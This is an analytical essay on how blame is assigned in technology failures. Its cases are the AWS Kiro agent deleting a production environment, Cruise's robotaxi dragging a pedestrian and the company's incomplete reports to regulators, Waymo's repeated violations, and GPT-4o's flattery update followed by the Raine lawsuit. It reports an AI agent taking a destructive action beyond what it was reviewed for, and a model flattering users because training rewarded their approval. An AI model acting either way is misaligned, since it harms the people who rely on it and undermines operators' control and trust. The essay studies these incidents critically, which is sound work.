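Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power, storage and hundreds of other services. One of them, Cost Explorer, shows customers their usage and spending. It failed in part of mainland China in mid-December 2025. The *Financial Times* (FT) reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to a Reuters summary, which The Standard ran as *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let a tool called Kiro make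 certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. It can write code, run commands and carry out a task by itself. An environment is the collection of servers, databases and settings on which a piece of software runs. Engineers often delete and rebuild environments during testing, where this does no harm. Deleting a production environment, the one customers are using, takes the service down until the environment is rebuilt.

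The evidence for the deletion is thinner than in the Uber case. AWS wrote an internal postmortem but did not release it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's system for building infrastructure from templates, but names no source. The published accounts also leave out what the engineer asked Kiro to do and whether anyone approved the deletion.

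### Amazon's rebuttal

Amazon replied in a blog post the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer had been using a misconfigured role (AWS's term for a set of permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. AWS therefore called AI's involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. AWS added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also stressed that the event was "extremely limited" and had prompted no customer inquiries, and rejected the FT's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

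Amazon is right that permissions mattered, since Kiro could not have deleted an environment it had no access to, but they explain only why the deletion was possible. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that a person didn't. A proper test would compare how often engineers and agents with the same permissions delete something they shouldn't. Amazon told the FT it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no such comparison. The nearest figures are for written code, so they are weak evidence about an agent operating a live service. CodeRabbit, a firm that sells code review, analysed 470 open-source code changes and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire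 database*.

The claim that Kiro requests authorisation "before taking any action" is too strong as a description of the current product. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent can edit files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". Kiro's *Privacy and security* specifies that commands the software doesn't recognise need approval even in this mode, so a command to delete an environment might well trigger a request. These pages date from 2026, and the version that AWS engineers used in December may have behaved differently.

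A more important question is whether Kiro requested approval in this case. If it did and the engineer approved the deletion, "user error" is a fair description of at least part of the cause. If someone had switched the requests off, the default is irrelevant, and AWS needs to explain why it allowed that on a production system. Amazon has not said which happened. A senior AWS employee told the FT that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the requests were off but doesn't prove it.

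Approval requests can be a weak safeguard even when they are turned on. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of data from Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked permission before 15.8 per cent of its actions and users agreed 97.1 per cent of the time, so they refused fewer than one in 200 of all its actions. In 13.4 per cent of sessions, approvals were turned off from the start, a setting that Giri and Raina, both AWS engineers, call risky for production work. The high approval rate may only mean that Kiro mostly proposed sensible actions. But users had also complained that they were tired of approving every request, and routine approval can lead to the complacency that the NTSB described in people who supervise automated cars.

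Amazon has a good case that the outage was small, since an interruption of Cost Explorer does not stop a customer's website from working. But the company chose its numbers carefully. AWS told reporters that the event had affected one of its two regions in mainland China, while the blog post described this as one of 39 regions worldwide. It called the event "brief" without giving a duration. The size of a failure also reveals little about its cause, and a small outage can expose the same weakness as a large one.

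According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, several employees told the FT about a second, earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon's post called the claim that this incident "impacted AWS" entirely false. An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The company was therefore disputing where the incident happened, but many readers of the post would have concluded that it never happened.

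### What "user error" combines

Amazon's phrase covers several different things: the permissions, the agent's action, the missing review and the company's wider push for AI tools.

Amazon told the FT that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An access system that grants more than its makers intended has a defect. Somebody set up the role wrongly, and it may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro, although "user error" suggests that the engineer was at fault. The FT also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. That was a design choice, and the engineer's excessive access would have mattered much less if the agent had had narrower permissions of its own.

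Whether deletion was a foolish choice depends on what information Kiro had about the environment and what the engineer had asked for. Nolan describes a comparable case that is better documented. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it make and execute the changes.

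Grigorev's self-criticism was reasonable because he had chosen how much freedom to give the agent. Amazon largely decides the roles, review rules and tools that an AWS engineer works with, so calling the Amazon outage "user error" would leave out more of the explanation than it would in Grigorev's case.

In both incidents the FT described, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that such access needs peer review, "AI or not". This partly supports Amazon, since it makes Kiro incidental, but in her view, the fault lay in how AWS controlled access.

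Weak review is common elsewhere too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it to a project.

Amazon reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers closely tracked adoption, and Gizmodo reports that the company steered staff towards Kiro over rival products. There is no evidence that this pressure led the engineer to use Kiro that day or to supervise it less.

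If most developers use AI every week, as the target intends, AI tools will be present at many outages they did not cause, which supports Amazon's use of the word "coincidence". But a company that works to put agents into everyday engineering can expect them to be involved in some failures, and has to design its permissions accordingly.

Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, makes the harsher argument that Amazon has cut staff, pushed the remaining engineers to adopt AI, and now blames them for not supervising it properly. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, but nobody has shown that the cuts affected the team behind Cost Explorer.

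Quinn is more persuasive about the company's reaction. He could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct newspaper coverage of a routine outage. Two months before the Cost Explorer failure, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and many other services, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software. AWS was evidently willing to admit a far more damaging fault in conventional software, but it was trying to sell Kiro and so had a reason to be more defensive about it.

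### The March outages

In March 2026 Amazon faced a similar dispute about its online shop. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the shop had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users had reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector.

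The FT and the broadcaster CNBC obtained internal documents for a meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

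In a second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that AWS had played no part. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Amazon called the cause of the one incident involving AI tools "unrelated to AI", but explained in the same post that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

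These two statements are hard to reconcile. By Amazon's own account, the tool drew bad advice from an outdated wiki, the engineer acted on it, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer was following the tool's advice, so "unrelated" is wrong. Amazon could still reasonably argue that the tool was not the main cause, because an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake. Santoro makes a similar argument about the analyst and the outdated military database.

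Amazon was also franker in the March post than in the February one. It still called the error "user error", but it acknowledged that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have, which is an admission about design.

The press coverage had faults too. Amazon says that the FT corrected some of its initial claims, which Amazon doesn't list, and that other outlets kept repeating the false ones. The reference to AI may have been deleted because it was embarrassing or because it was incorrect. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* still confidently concluded that the trouble came from "relying on a powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards", even though perhaps only one of the outages involved AI.

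### Bots and staff in the headlines

Most headlines about the December outage blamed either the software or the employees. Tom's Hardware (*AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*) and Engadget blamed the software, and The Decoder wrote in its headline that the tool decided to delete the system. Futurism wrote of "blundering AI agents". The word "blunder" suggests a careless person and draws attention away from whoever gave the agent its access.

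Gizmodo's headline put the staff in the position of scapegoats. So did one from The Verge, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) reproduces: "Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake". Both reported Amazon's explanation and contradicted it in the same line. (The database's own entry, which a machine classified, gives "AI" as the main cause.)

CRN took the opposite side with "Amazon Confirms", which made Amazon's denial of an accusation look like a finding. TechRadar blamed AI in its headline, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, then blamed users and "misconfigured AI tools" in its summary, although Amazon had said that the access controls were misconfigured. TechTarget's "review gap" was the most informative phrase because it named something AWS could change. None of these headlines mentioned the managers who decided what an agent could do without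 a second person's approval.

### The four questions for the Kiro outage

By Amazon's account, the access controls did not work as specified, so they had a defect. Kiro may have worked as designed, since it was built to carry out tasks with the permissions it received, but nobody outside Amazon can tell without seeing the engineer's instructions.

Some evidence suggests that AWS had accepted the risk beforehand. It had let agents share their operators' permissions, and some engineers could change production systems alone. The senior employee who spoke to the FT called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but said so only afterward, and no earlier warning has become public. Uber, by contrast, had already caught operators using their phones.

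AWS had a safer design available, because it already required a second approval in comparable work. A second approval causes delay, which matters most when engineers are repairing a broken service at night. Another option is to let an agent investigate but not make changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Kiro's own operations team did this by giving an agent read-only access to AWS accounts. In one case the agent diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on call. This was a later system with a narrower job, so it does not show that a read-only agent could have done the work Kiro was given in December.

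After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. These changes go beyond correcting one misconfigured role, which implies that AWS saw a weakness in letting one engineer, with or without an agent, change a live service unchecked. They do not prove that the earlier arrangement was negligent or that Kiro caused the outage. Peer review guards against human mistakes too, which fits Amazon's claim that any tool could have done the damage, and a reviewer might have approved the deletion anyway. Amazon also says it reviews incidents and adds safeguards however small the impact.

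AWS has since given agents more independence in other ways. In August 2026 it released Kiro Crew, which lets several agents continue work such as incident investigation and migrations without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). The "Approve for me" feature that Giri and Raina announced in November uses a language model to review actions that the user's rules don't cover. The model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. Amazon had cited requests for authorisation as a safeguard in February, but with this feature switched on, routine requests no longer reach a person.

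## A robotaxi crash treated as a rare event: Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. It was run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM). Uber, Tesla and Amazon could each point to a person who had been in charge of the system, but Cruise had no such person in the car. It blamed the driver of another car for the crash, with good reason, and its chief executive called the event an "edge case".

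Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. Findings against Cruise in these documents therefore deserve more weight than findings in its favour.

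### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 pm a woman started to cross Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

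Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Exponent's own calculations make this hard to accept. To avoid her completely, the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. That gave the software about two seconds to start braking, but it sent the command a quarter of a second before impact.

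Exponent has better support for its claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the analysis keeps switching between a human and a robot as its standard of comparison. The industry has often promoted its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people.

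The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its predicted paths for the two of them pointed to a collision. However, it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own route and did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

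### Why the car moved again

Cruise programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a more serious collision. After a less serious one, a car could pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The response depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on which side of the car had taken the impact.

The software located an impact by looking up where it had been tracking the object just beforehand. By then it had largely lost track of the woman. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and she was mostly hidden from the lidars, its distance-measuring laser sensors. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in their view. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

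The software made this choice because it got her position wrong, not because it no longer classified her as a pedestrian. After a collision, it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's rule therefore allowed a car to drive on after hitting a person, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side.

A second error kept the car from staying put. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another.

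The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent reported no evidence of hardware failures or "software faults" that could have contributed to the crash. Yet about six weeks earlier, Cruise had told NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same behaviour was a defect, present in all 950 of its driverless systems. Koopman reads Exponent's finding as a sign that engineers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", where everything runs as built but is not good enough for the situation.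 That term fits the tracking well but the map poorly, because a mislabelled lane edge is an ordinary mistake.

### Pulling over as a tradeoff

A robotaxi has good reasons to leave the traffic lane, because another driver may run into a stationary car and a blocked street can delay an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and in August 2023 a line of them stopped in the North Beach district. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

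Koopman suggests this criticism may have pushed Cruise towards a design that cleared the road quickly. He has no internal document to prove it, and Cruise redacted most of what Exponent wrote about the reasons for Cruise's pullover rules. But Cruise told NHTSA that the manoeuvre was meant to limit "safety risks and other disruption", so traffic was at least part of the purpose.

Moving a car after a collision can be dangerous because a person may be beside or beneath it. The Cruise car was trying to reach a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the stop with the lowest risk available. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for a remote operator before moving.

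Cruise already had such operators, who were contractors in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was moving. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". A pause of about ten seconds would have given them a chance to intervene. That might not have been enough, because the same team reported the crash to Cruise as a minor collision. Even so, briefly blocking a lane seems minor compared with the injury that waiting could have prevented.

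### What Cruise told the press and regulators

The first news reports blamed Cruise alone, and the fire department did not mention the Nissan in its statement. Cruise had video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its executives spent the night trying to correct this account. Its head of government affairs wanted to show regulators a clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver". The police also concluded that the Nissan's driver was most at fault.

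Cruise's correction introduced a new error. Shortly after midnight, its press team drafted a line saying that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was wrong. At 3:45 am an engineer posted an internal message explaining that the car had moved with her underneath, and more than 100 employees knew by morning. Senior leaders discussed amending the company's public statement and decided not to. Staff continued to give reporters the false line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact, and several outlets published the claim. The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician about it.

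Cruise planned to show regulators a full 45-second video without explaining what it showed. Connection problems interrupted the video in the meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and no one from Cruise told either agency in words that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV maintains that it never saw that part of the video. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later, and it discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport officials. But its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging, although the instructions were to give details of what happened after the crash.

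Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's lawyers, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. However, the firm had not interviewed the regulators, and some employees said they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

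The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

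The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. All of them concerned what Cruise had disclosed, not the decision to let a car move after hitting someone.

### How rare the event was

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. The fleet kept driving for another three weeks.

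How rare the crash was depends on how narrowly one describes it. A hit-and-run driver may never again throw a pedestrian over his car and into the path of a robotaxi. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the robotaxi could have tracked her. But Cruise explained in its recall filing that the same faulty response could follow any collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the robotaxi's path. Someone who had tripped or collapsed in the road would fit that description.

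Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, and concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It still called the crash a "singular incident" in the filing that reported this estimate.

Cruise had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. At the estimated rate, it should have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such events over that distance, so it was somewhat unlucky to have one so early. A larger fleet would not need bad luck. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Dividing that by 100 million gives 2.7 events, and dividing by 10 million gives 27.1. A fault as rare as Cruise's would therefore have caused roughly 3 to 27 dangerous collisions over Waymo's mileage, if nobody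 had fixed it in the meantime. (This is not an estimate of Waymo's own risk, since its software is different.)

By comparison, human driving in the United States led to 36,560 deaths in 2018, or roughly one for every 90 million miles. Cruise's estimate covers collisions that risk serious injury, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they are close enough to show that one event in 10 million miles is not negligible for a car. Cruise's rate was also for a single fault. NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

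### Waymo's school buses and construction zones

Waymo has had problems that are harder to call edge cases, because they kept happening. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times in late 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. It had already updated the software by then, but the district said violations had continued after an earlier update.

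On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the agency called the recurring incursions an imminent hazard and said they had persisted despite an earlier restriction and fixes that followed similar incidents in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared clip of a separate incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

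Waymo complied and extended the pause to its freeway routes elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo told reporters that safety was the foundation of its work and, according to Fortune (November 2026), said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had issued two more safety recalls, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops (November 2026).

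After the first few incidents and an attempted repair, a company can no longer call a situation an edge case on the grounds that it was unforeseen. The problem may still be difficult, but the company then has to justify driving in those conditions before solving it. Stopped school buses and road works were also ordinary parts of driving before Waymo's cars encountered them. A rate per mile can hide failures in these situations, because most miles include neither. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be more informative.

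Waymo's best defence is its overall record. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. IIHS, an independent research institute funded by insurers, also found 68 per cent fewer crashes in four cities in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counting only those that a person would typically report to the police.

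The institute's researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, which were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for its rivals.

If these figures are right, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would probably lead to more injuries, because people would make many of the same trips in cars with human drivers. That is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against a restriction on freeways alone, where the DMV had found a specific problem. A car that enters a construction zone and happens to miss the workers does not appear in crash statistics, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. Vogt had also appealed to an overall safety record in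 2023, based on far fewer miles.

### Defect and design in the Cruise crash

The rule about pulling over worked as Cruise had specified, since the software had classified the collision as a side impact. But the software misidentified both the location of the impact and the edge of the lane, and those errors were ordinary defects. The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore mixed, and "bug" fairly describes part of the failure.

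Cruise had also decided to let its cars move after some collisions with people without a human checking first. Safety then depended on the software correctly locating a person whom the car's sensors might barely detect. No public evidence shows that anyone at Cruise had warned of this particular danger, so the case that the company knowingly accepted it is weaker than the case against Uber, which had already caught its operators using phones.

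The cars could already make an emergency stop and stay there, which would have been safer. Doing this after every collision that might have involved a person would have blocked more lanes, sometimes after a trivial bump. Koopman thinks Cruise should also have kept safety drivers in its cars for longer. A driver could probably have prevented the dragging, but keeping drivers would have been much more expensive and would have delayed the driverless service Cruise was trying to build.

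In the recall, Cruise updated its collision detection software and told NHTSA that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain whether it had changed the rule or only made the software better at locating an impact. If it only improved the software's accuracy, a car could still drive off after hitting someone with its side. The recall also did not address the car's failure, seconds before the impact, to react to a collision in the next lane.

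## ChatGPT's flattery: a faulty update, a training decision or misuse

Cruise had a written rule about when its cars should pull over, but ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had no rule requiring it to flatter people. Yet for several days in April 2025, after an update, it praised almost anything its users typed. OpenAI traced the flattery to its training methods and admitted that releasing the update had been a mistake. Four months later, the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in an earlier version of the same model sued OpenAI over his death, and the company blamed misuse.

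### The update and the rollback

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024 and updated several times to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI began rolling out another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post about a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT had called the idea "genius" and, according to the post's title, advised the user to invest $30,000 in it.

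Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before the user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

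OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison called it "relatively thin". The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. That is true but largely irrelevant, because asking whether a business plan is sound does not express a preference for a wrong answer.

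### How a reward for approval produces flattery

OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that the company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

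The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases but, as far as OpenAI could tell, not in general.

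For example, a user might ask about a weak business plan, and the model might produce one candid answer and one flattering answer. The main signal scores the candid answer higher, while users' clicks favour the flattering one. Each answer's total reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
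| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training makes candid answers more likely with the first pair of weights and flattering answers more likely with equal weights, although the answers and their scores are the same in both cases.

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one when user approval carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Two changes can therefore be harmless separately but harmful together, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. Suppose the main signal starts with a weight of 0.8 and user approval with 0.2, and one change moves 0.1 from the main signal to user approval. The candid answer still scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. A second change of the same size would give the same result on its own. But with both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published its real weights,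 so outsiders cannot tell how far the balance moved.

### The tests and the decision to launch

Before release, the update went through four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no problem |
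| Expert spot checks, known as "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small group of users trying the new version, with their clicks, preferences and usage compared | Favourable |

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against flattery because they partly measured thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had also used as the new reward signal in training. In the invented example, the flattering answer would score 0.9 to the other answer's 0.4 if the test measured only user approval.

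None of OpenAI's release checks tracked sycophancy specifically, although the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Their work had not yet become part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to rely on the good test results or the impressions of some expert testers. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

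Accounts differ on how clearly experts had warned OpenAI. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of a later *New York Times* report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it anyway because users in the A/B tests had returned more often.

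OpenAI had an obvious interest in the milder version. But it wrote its account within roughly a week of the launch, while the newspaper's investigation came out about seven months later, when people may have remembered their warnings as clearer than they were. In both versions, people whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts, and the company gave more weight to the users' response.

### Why people called it a bug

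Willison described the episode as a "bug in ChatGPT's personality". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the second explanation to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". "Bug" is a natural word for a software developer to use here, because the behaviour arrived with an update, nobody had asked for it, and restoring the old version removed it.

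The flattery was also a defect by a stricter standard, the specification test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

However, "bug" poorly describes what needed repair. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an error in the code, and neither of its posts uses the word "bug". The training process raised the score it was set up to raise. OpenAI's staff chose the extra signal, how to balance the signals, and which tests to run, and then approved the launch. Willison himself thought the biggest mistake was the decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

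*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of a *Times* investigation, described a company that "turns a dial" on its product and "inadvertently destabilises" some users' minds. This description is better than "bug" because it separates the deliberate change from its unintended result.

Some experts saw sycophancy as a problem for the whole industry and told Fortune (2025) that it had no easy fix. They said that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. They may well be right about sycophancy in general, but OpenAI removed the excess in about a day by going back to the previous version, so the amount of flattery users met in late April was not inevitable.

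OpenAI handled the aftermath fairly well. It reversed the update within days, published two explanations and said the error was its own decision to launch, without blaming users for clicking on answers they liked. Amazon, by comparison, has not released its postmortem of the Kiro outage. OpenAI also didn't set out to flatter people, which would have been worse than failing to notice that a model had started doing it. But it already knew about the risk, and admitting the error was fairly easy because the update had mostly brought ridicule and the old version was ready to use.

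### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' suit concerns GPT-4o as OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and operated it afterwards. There were other signs of trouble before the update. The Star reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

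Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August. According to their complaint, their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months treated it as his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

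The choices they list include a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, availability at all hours and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short in 2024 to launch GPT-4o sooner, under pressure from Google and other competitors.

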